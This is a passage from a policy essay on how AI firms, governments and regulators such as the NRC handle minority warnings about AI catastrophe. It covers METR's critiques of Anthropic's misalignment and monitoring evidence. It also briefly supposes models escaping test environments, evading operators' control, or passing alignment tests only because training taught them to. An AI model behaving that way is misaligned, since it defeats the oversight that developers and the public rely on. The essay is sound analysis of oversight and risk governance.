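Anthropic had received few public rebukes of this kind before 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* reported that he also cited conflicts over values. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

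Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

He was also reporting what his colleagues believed, which outsiders could not easily know, and two of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

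These statements are stronger evidence of opinion inside the company than Coxon's resignation alone, because Hubinger and Marks still worked there and had little to gain by embarrassing their employer. But they are only two people who chose to speak. Anthropic could test Marks's claim about seniority by surveying its staff anonymously and publishing the distribution of estimates by level. The survey would also show whether those who fear extinction are a minority inside Anthropic.

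Hubinger later qualified his warning, saying he considered today's models low risk but worried about future ones that could repeatedly improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. His warning is therefore a forecast, which whistleblower laws do not fit well.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower law was first written to protect people who report wrongdoing. The "Right to Warn" signatories considered it insufficient because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". Legislators have since tried to extend protection to people who warn about some of those risks.

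| | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the matter |
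| **EU AI Act**, with the EU's whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others with a working relationship | A breach of the act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act**, a US federal bill | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress or managers |

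SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The largest developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and inform their directors and officers every quarter.

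In Europe, the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. People who report breaches of the act have been protected from retaliation since August 2026. In the United States, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties would let whistleblowers who face retaliation claim reinstatement and double back pay. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

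An employee who discovers that the company skipped a safety test it had publicly promised can use SB 53, because the act requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. An employee who has seen a model escape from a test environment can probably use it too, since the escape is evidence of a specific danger even if nobody broke a rule. The act is much harder to apply to Hubinger's forecast, because he thinks current models are low risk and would struggle to argue that the company's present activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Coxon worked on how to train models, so he might not count as someone responsible for managing safety incidents. Both men also spoke on social media, while SB 53 covers reports to officials and to people inside the company.

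Extending legal protection to every forecast would cause problems. A court can decide whether a company skipped a test, but it has no good way to decide whether a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction is reasonable. A company might also find it hard to dismiss an incompetent employee who had once predicted a disaster. A narrower rule would protect the act of stating a forecast through an agreed channel, whatever its content, and leave the company free to reject the forecast.

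Laws that protect whistleblowers do not guarantee that a company will answer their concerns. The monthly updates required by California's SB 53 come closest to a proper hearing, because they create a record and bring the concern to people who make decisions. But an update can report that an investigation has closed without saying which premise the company disputed. The EU's whistleblower directive requires larger employers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, but when the report is a prediction, that feedback can also leave out which premise the employer disputed. Legal bans on reprisals do not always prevent them either, and reprisals have occurred at public agencies with much older protections.

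### Disagreement that a company allows outsiders to publish

Companies can also invite outsiders to disagree. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part on misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend) for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

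The reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low as their best guess, but rejected much of the case for it. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. An official who reads only that both organisations rated the risk as low would miss this disagreement, which is the most important one because limited capability will stop protecting people as models improve, while good safeguards may keep working.

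The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and has gone unnoticed. But one of the claims supporting this conclusion is only that training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment, and Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment existed. The argument therefore depends heavily on tests that METR does not trust to detect the misalignment.

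Anthropic also withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had raised similar objections before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. In March METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. Anthropic allowed a recurring criticism to be made public, which few companies do, but the October review suggests it had not resolved the underlying problem.

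Two more METR documents followed on 5 November, after Anthropic had agreed to give evaluators much greater access. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automating AI research. For the second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had best informed them, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

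That reason is plausible, and it would apply even if Anthropic cared only about safety, since faster rivals might be more dangerous. But the evidence a company most needs to keep secret may also be the evidence that would settle the argument. METR negotiated the right to tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

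Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that trusting auditors is enough. She argues that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is too immature for auditors to "verify" much, because companies do not make standardised claims and there are no settled methods for testing them. A model may also do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. Her argument is especially strong for minority forecasts, because if only six or seven approved people can see the evidence, an expert outside that group cannot discover that the majority has misread it.

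Anthropic has sometimes answered critics who had no special access. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published nine complaints about its conduct, and Dario Amodei replied at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei called four of the items ordinary business, conceded that three could have been handled better, and defended the other two as necessary flexibility. One of those two was a revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei addressed each complaint on its merits, a kind of reply Raghuram Rajan never received at the IMF, but the exchange also confirmed that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

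### A six-week delay

A month later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for the model than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

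The delay followed months of warnings from inside the industry, but it is hard to say which of them mattered. Amodei had signed the July statement. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, he published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he attributed his change of mind partly to a sharp acceleration in AI progress since the summer. Because he already agreed with the warnings, the delay does not show how the company treats people he disagrees with.

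Amodei explained why he disagrees with the most worried staff. He rejected the idea of a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, people would lose the benefits of AI, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Hubinger's statement that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence bears directly on Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely, because careful work can reduce a risk only if somebody knows what that work should be.

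Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a December response to the essay, the AI Futures Project instead modelled how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median was two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A company can give up much of its lead with little effect on when the technology arrives, because its own research continues and its competitors keep working.

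Two or three extra days would be of almost no use to a government preparing for dangerous AI. But the estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If better security prevents the theft of a model, or better training prevents one from deceiving its operators, the benefit could be much larger than that of the extra days. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the extra days.

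Critics doubt that a company should be making these choices. After the September essay, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei's November essay partly meets this objection by proposing legislation, including audit requirements and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Until such a law exists, Anthropic alone decides when its delay ends.

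Anthropic could avoid one mistake of the 1976 swine flu campaign by publishing in advance the alignment and security standard its next model must meet, and by letting METR report in January whether the company has met it. The decision to resume training would then depend on METR's findings rather than on six weeks having passed.

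## How governments have treated warnings about AI

A government can make competing AI companies delay their models, which no single company can do. Governments quickly took up the catastrophe forecast in 2023. Two years later, several played it down, even though the published evidence had not become more reassuring.

### From one sentence to a summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people with very different forecasts could support it. The range of signatories made the concern hard to dismiss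 as a fringe opinion, but the text contained no specific prediction for officials to check.

Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the United Kingdom would host a summit on AI safety. The signatories probably had some influence, but Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies a week before the statement, and in April his government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. ChatGPT's success had also drawn ministers' attention to AI. The public record does not show how much each of these contributed to the decision. Disasters are a common explanation for official action, but no AI disaster had occurred.

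At a summit at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

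These measures cost little. Suppose a catastrophe would cost Britain £10 trillion, nearly four years of national output. Spending £100 million is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which even a sceptic might grant. A pause that cost 1% of a year's output, about £27 billion, would have to lower it by 270 times as much. Sunak's position was consistent with this reasoning. In a speech before the summit, he acknowledged that people might lose control of AI in the most extreme cases, but said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet and that he would not rush to regulate.

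### The turn in 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later, France hosted the next big summit in Paris and called it the "AI Action Summit". The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, and that established companies asking for safety rules might want protection from competitors.

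The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Unlike Vance, the British government objected that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. Within days Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their work changed less than the language used to describe it, and both continued to test models for dangerous capabilities.

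The American election explains the turn better than new evidence about the risk does. The Republican platform had promised in 2024 to repeal Biden's order. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments had commissioned after Bletchley, came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit and did not conclude that the danger had passed. Trump's adviser David Sacks declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong because progress had disappointed, but he did so in August, after the turn. Fear of losing a race with China also mattered to officials, and a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek increased that fear in January 2025. It is unclear how much the model's release added, because the promise of repeal came first.

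### Which warnings moved officials in 2026

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reckless intervention because officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion, without any statutory process. The administration had objected to safety rules as a burden on business, but the power it used was blunter than what most of those rules would have given it.

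The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also became more active on AI policy in 2026. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send one another money. Mueller's account relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks. If it is right, the warning had advantages that a forecast of extinction lacks. It concerned a particular system, it came from firms that would lose money if that system failed, and officials could protect the system without slowing AI.

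Bessent's department responded differently to a warning from its own staff. In July the news organisation NOTUS obtained a draft in which career analysts compared parts of the AI market to the dotcom bubble. According to the NOTUS article *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers*, the analysts thought a downturn would spread from AI companies to banks, private lenders, chipmakers and utilities. They expected a less immediate crash than in the early 2000s, and noted that many leading AI companies were profitable and had healthier balance sheets than their dotcom predecessors. The draft had been finished for weeks and was awaiting formal approval.

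A Treasury spokesperson dismissed the findings as unvetted and unrepresentative of the department's views. The spokesperson said the official position was that AI "will be a key driver of America’s new Golden Age". Other news organisations have only repeated NOTUS's account of the draft, but the spokesperson's reply makes it unlikely that the document was invented. It is fair to call an unapproved draft "unvetted", but doing so does not identify a mistake in the analysis.

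The analysts' concern was unusual only inside the administration. Fortune reported that in late June the Bank for International Settlements, which coordinates the world's central banks, had publicly likened the AI boom to earlier investment manias that ended in recession. In January, a letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had argued that AI investment appeared to exceed any realistic near-term demand. Bessent had meanwhile told other G7 leaders that the biggest risk was China getting ahead. A financial downturn is far from a catastrophe in the sense used here, but the episode illustrates how a forecast common among outside experts can become a minority forecast in a department committed to the opposite view.

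### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Before the election, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and other Senate Democrats had asked the Treasury to demand non-public data and report on the danger of an AI debt bubble, according to NOTUS. In June Warren proposed a bill to make financial firms disclose this information.

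A majority makes it easier to hold hearings on such a bill and pass it, though Trump could still veto it. Because the bill concerns investment losses, support for it would not show that Congress had accepted a forecast of catastrophe.

The election result is weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because a party can win by wide margins for many reasons. AI company staff gave public warnings in July and September, during the campaign. Lennard observed that people were also turning against data centres and AI in classrooms at about that time. The result cannot show which of these mattered, if any did. Politicians may still act on the belief that AI wins votes. If they do, they have more reason to legislate on problems voters can see for themselves than on loss of control, unless one law covers both.

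### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

Ministers can learn what experts think from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and a secretariat in the British government supports. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the original drafting rules. Writers must state clearly where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and make no policy recommendations. The Chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

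Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts of the report. If the members cannot agree, the Chair decides. A member who still disagrees may have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix. The rules do not give this right to the researchers who write the report or to outside experts whose forecasts it leaves out.

The UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, records only one dissent. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, found the general tone excessively negative. He worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted more on social effects and called human rights a significant omission.

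The interim report printed Seoighe's objections without a reply. He later said that the British team had addressed his point about human rights in subsequent versions, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, so that objection mostly got a proper hearing. As for his objection to the tone, readers cannot tell whether the writers thought he was wrong or thought a negative tone was justified.

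The 2025 edition followed the same rules, according to the UK government (2025). Its contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2024 rules covered only the first report and its interim version, and it is unclear whether panel members could still have dissent recorded in the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its table of contents lists no section for differing views, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor. The disclaimer protects contributors from being held to sentences they dispute, but readers cannot tell from it which sentences those are.

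Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about loss of control. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find such outcomes implausible, either because they think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's intentions, and whether people will deploy them where they can do harm. They conclude that the likelihood of losing control is uncertain and that the potential severity is extreme.

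This breakdown lets an official ask for evidence on each question separately. But the passage doesn't give the number of experts on each side or the probabilities they assign. "Some experts" could mean half the field or a handful of people, and a minister might respond differently to each. The 2026 edition used the Forecasting Research Institute's work for its scenarios of AI progress, so numerical forecasts were already among its sources.

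An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had published a figure of just over three hours for one model at an 80% success rate. A dissenter who expected such a jump would have been proved right before the next edition came out.

### The United Nations panel

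The second official assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN set up in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must disclose conflicts of interest and produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution contains no rule for handling disagreement among the members.

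Governments left the UN's AI panel without detailed rules partly on purpose. They could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says those countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's leaders therefore have to write its rules themselves.

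The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that the UN's AI panel publish notes of dissenting opinions, and approve its report by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the British delegate asked them to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to make the procedure public. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate as calling the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. This objection concerned the UN's role, and came five months before the panel published any findings.

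The panel published its first findings in July, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its members describe their task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. They present the text as a "broad consensus" and add that no member is expected to endorse every point. In the executive summary, they warn that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they do not mention there that experts disagree about how likely such outcomes are.

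Tucker and colleagues object that this obscures differences the panel is meant to reveal. They want the panel to publish how it treats minority positions and what it counts as consensus. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not an opponent of the idea. The missing minority in this case may be the sceptics. The executive summary does not show whether any panel member considers catastrophe implausible, and members who consider it likely cannot state a probability there.

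Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel gives catastrophic risk more prominence than present harms. The executive summary only partly supports this complaint, because its discussion of risks begins with child abuse images, deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs.

The two assessments are not fully independent. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and he signed the 2023 statement. Two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the panel. Overlap is hard to avoid when few people have the expertise, but it makes agreement between the documents weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

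### The comparison with climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more power over the text. They discuss and agree on the summary for policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists who wrote the underlying report (IPCC factsheet, 2018). They accept the full report without line-by-line discussion. By contrast, the UN AI panel's findings need no UN review or approval, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel. Bengio also has the final say on the report he chairs.

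Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to reject the summary later, because its own delegates have agreed to it. It also favours wording that nobody objects to, which disadvantages minority forecasts. But if consensus proves impossible, the IPCC's rules require differing views to be explained and, on request, recorded. Neither AI body clearly offers dissenters this at present. Slides published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists, quote a further IPCC rule that lead authors must record scientifically valid views even if they cannot be reconciled with the consensus.

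That rule covers any scientific view, whether or not its holder has a seat on the panel. Its weakness is that the authors decide which views are valid. A forecast of AI catastrophe rests more on argument than on measurement, so people would dispute the authors' judgement of it. The IPCC's full cycle, which takes six or seven years, would also be too slow for AI.

### The case for official caution

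The strongest reason for caution about acting early is that early measures can be hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too soon can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel describes a similar dilemma but mentions only the danger of waiting. An official who hears only about that danger will underestimate the harm a false alarm can do.

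The benefits lost to a measure also depend on what it covers. The UN panel credits AI with predicting the structures of more than 200 million proteins and helping radiologists to detect breast cancer earlier. A ban on AI research would sacrifice such work, but a pause on the largest general-purpose models need not affect a specialised system that reads scans. The loss of these benefits is therefore a weak objection to such a pause.

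Vance's suspicion of established companies is also reasonable. The heads of three leading developers signed the 2023 statement, and industry may also influence the official assessments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 safety report, and Oweke counts four members of the UN panel whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. But companies also lobby against rules, so officials who discount a warning because its author might profit from regulation should also consider who would profit if the government did nothing.

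Officials have reason to address present harms regardless of anyone's forecast. A ministry can count fraud cases before and after a new law to learn whether it worked, but it cannot do this with a law meant to prevent human extinction. Work on present harms conflicts less with work on extinction risk when one measure would help with both. For example, a duty to report serious incidents would give officials information about fraud and about AI agents that evade their operators' control.

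These are reasons to choose cheap, reversible or dual-purpose measures, and sometimes to do nothing, but officials should still answer the warning. The Treasury could reject its analysts' view of the AI market and still publish their draft, with a reply naming the assumption it disputes and the evidence that would change its mind.

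## What the records of official dissent channels show

Managers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, have to give reasons when they reject a formal objection, whereas the Treasury's spokesperson could call the analysts' draft unvetted without saying what was wrong with it. The NRC has two dissent channels, formal procedures through which staff can record disagreement and receive an answer. It has surveyed staff about them since the 1990s and published much of what it found, so its record is a good source of evidence on how such channels work.

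### How staff object at the NRC

NRC staff use non-concurrence to object to a draft document. Reviewers normally sign a draft to show that they agree with it. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) gives the example of a plant inspection report that ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed. A reviewer who disagrees and cannot settle the matter informally can refuse to concur and fill in a form, and the agency must then reply in writing. Only employees who helped write or review the document can do this, according to the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*.

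A Differing Professional Opinion challenges a position that the agency has already adopted. Any employee or contractor can file one on a technical, legal or policy question, and so can someone whose non-concurrence failed. Under the current rules (NRC, 2023), an office director, a regional administrator or a deputy receives the case and sets up a panel of employees who know the subject. The filer can nominate one member. The panel reports its conclusions to the official who set it up, who makes the decision and must explain it to the filer. The agency aims to finish within 135 business days. A dissatisfied filer can appeal to the executive director for operations (the agency's most senior staff official) or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The agency aims to finish appeals within 77 business days.

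This is formally a proper hearing, but the panel members all work for the agency, and the manager who decides may run the office whose position is in dispute. The reply can also come too late. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a reactor with a heavily damaged emergency diesel generator. Its licence allowed it to run for ten days with one generator out of service, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC agreed, and one or more of its staff filed opinions against the decision. Today's target would give the agency 27 weeks to answer, but a 62-day permission expires in about nine. Senior officials are supposed to act at once on a filing that appears urgent for public safety, but they must first agree that it is urgent.

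### Decisions without a record of results

Staff seldom file these opinions. The NRC reported in 2014 that it had received 28 since 2004 and decided 24, and that one filer had withdrawn. The agency had about 3,750 employees in 2012, so this was less than one opinion a year for every thousand staff. The NRC did not report how many of the 24 decisions changed anything, which would be the most useful figure for judging the channel's value.

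It did survey the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, eight said the panel was knowledgeable and impartial, and seven said the process added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. These results are good, but the sample was tiny and excluded everyone who had quit, and people who felt badly treated were probably more likely to quit.

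Filers gave a worse account of the procedure in 2000, before the agency revised it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) drew on interviews with 27 people who had used it. Of the 21 who offered an opinion, 11 thought it ineffective, and only nine of the 27 believed that the agency had directly addressed their issue. One director replied seven months after receiving a panel's advice, when the reply was due within about seven days. Another case had been open for about nine years. A former employee said that his panel included someone who was in effect checking their own calculations. He left the agency, he said, because of hostility after the filing, and the 2014 survey therefore could not have reached him. Even so, 18 of the 27 said they would use the procedure again, some because they felt strongly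 about the issue.

The auditors found that the NRC had no accurate list of its cases. Record-keeping later improved, but not enough to show whether the channels worked. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures and compared them with the agency's tracking data. The data confirmed the complaints about delay but did not cover the other concerns. Harrison also warned against judging the channels by the number of filings, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. More filings might mean that staff trust the procedure, or that managers have stopped listening to them informally.

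Harrison reports that interviewees broadly agreed the NRC would keep both channels even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer. That is a fair reason to have a dissent channel, but an institution that also wants the channel to prevent disasters needs to know how often the dissenters were right.

### What 15% of the staff said

The NRC and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, have published opposite accounts of whether staff would use the Differing Professional Opinion procedure. The agency said in 2014 that only 15% would be unwilling to use it. Lochbaum wrote in the group's report, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), that only 15% would be willing, and the group repeats the claim on its 2017 web page for the report.

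Both figures come from the Inspector General's surveys of the whole workforce. In the most recent survey that either side could have meant, 2,981 of 3,755 employees (79%) replied, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2012 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2013). Lochbaum described the same results in 2015, two years before the disputed report. The agency repeated the survey in 2015, with a 70% response rate, and summarised the answers in a study of reprisals that it released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

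| Account | Survey year | Willing | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2014 | 2012 | not given | 15% |
| Lochbaum, 2015 | 2012 | 69% | 15% |
| Lochbaum, 2017 | 2012 | 15% | not given |
| NRC, 2018 | 2015 | about 62% | about 15% |

The agency read the answer correctly, and Lochbaum's 2017 report reversed it. About 450 of the 2012 respondents were unwilling to use the procedure. In 2015, 82% of the unwilling, or about 12% of all respondents, said they feared negative consequences.

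The reprisal study may contain a similar error. In 2012, 18% of staff worried that filing an opinion could affect their careers and 46% were unsure, which leaves 36% who were not worried. The study reports that in 2015 about a third expected harm to a career and about half did not know. Either the share who were worried nearly doubled in three years, or the 2015 figure of about a third is actually the share who did not expect harm.

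Managers viewed the channels much more favourably than their staff did. In the 2012 survey, senior managers gave favourable answers to 86% of the questions about the two procedures, compared with 55% for employees with no supervisory role. Executives who rely on their own impressions will therefore tend to overestimate how safe it is to dissent.

### Reprisals, reported and suspected

People who had refused to concur with a draft were far less positive than the nine who had filed opinions. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* reported a 2013 survey in which 63% of those who had refused to concur felt excluded from work activities and 75% said they had received poor performance reviews. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Yet the NRC (2014) wrote that its assessment of the procedure "provided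 encouraging feedback", while acknowledging that some areas needed work.

Government Executive gave no sample size. Before releasing the reprisal study, the NRC removed the response figures, saying the group was small and the figures might expose individuals. If 19 people replied, for example, 12 felt excluded and six thought the agency had fully considered their views. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. The survey is good evidence that some objectors felt punished, but not of how common this was.

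In 2010, the Inspector General investigated the complaints about performance reviews. Several people had received lower ratings after they refused to concur, but the auditors could not show that refusing was the cause. A fair test would compare the objectors with similar colleagues who had not objected, since some of them will have received lower ratings too.

The reprisal study counted about five reports of reprisal in three years, but in the 2015 survey, 20% of staff said that within the past year they had heard of someone who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view. Both figures can be accurate, because hundreds of people may hear about a single case and many victims may never complain. The NRC could not say more because it kept no central record of complaints and did not know how many it had upheld. The study did not conclude that reprisals were pervasive, but it argued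 that believing in them does harm anyway, because people who expect punishment stay quiet.

*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) includes an uncensored page from a study of reprisals at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to that page, everyone who had filed a dissenting opinion and answered a 2016 survey reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum concedes that "everyone" could have been one person. The study also found that the NRC had no specific policy on reprisals against staff who raise concerns about the agency's work. By 2023, the NRC had adopted a procedure for investigating allegations of such reprisals.

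### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have a more direct route to senior officials through the Dissent Channel, which Secretary of State William Rogers created in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for staff who disagreed with foreign policy. The secretary's policy planning staff handles the messages and passes them to the secretary and other senior officials. The department's rules forbid reprisals and require an acknowledgement within two working days and, normally, a full reply within 30 to 60. Unlike the NRC, the department appoints no panel, and it does not routinely publish the messages or the replies.

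Diplomats usually send a handful of dissent messages a year, and few have visibly changed policy. In 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government, which President Obama did not order. In 2017, about a thousand signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary responded that they should "either get with the program or they can go". Reprisals are banned in writing, but the ban offers dissenters limited reassurance when the president's spokesman makes such statements.

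Most of the well-known messages objected to a policy, but one from Kabul was a forecast. The Wall Street Journal later reported that 23 US embassy staff sent a cable on 13 July 2021 warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left at the end of August, and urging a faster evacuation. Kabul fell on 15 August. A reply sent 30 working days after the cable, on 24 August, would have met the department's target but arrived after the city had fallen.

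Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told Congress that he had read and answered the cable, and that it had not predicted a collapse before the troops left. The dissenters were also too optimistic on that point, but they were closer to the truth than officials who expected the government to hold out for months. Their advice to hurry would have been sound on either timetable. The department resisted showing the cable to Congress because it feared that disclosure would discourage future dissent, but in 2023, after a subpoena, it let members of a House committee read it with the signatories' names removed.

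### Israel's official contrarians

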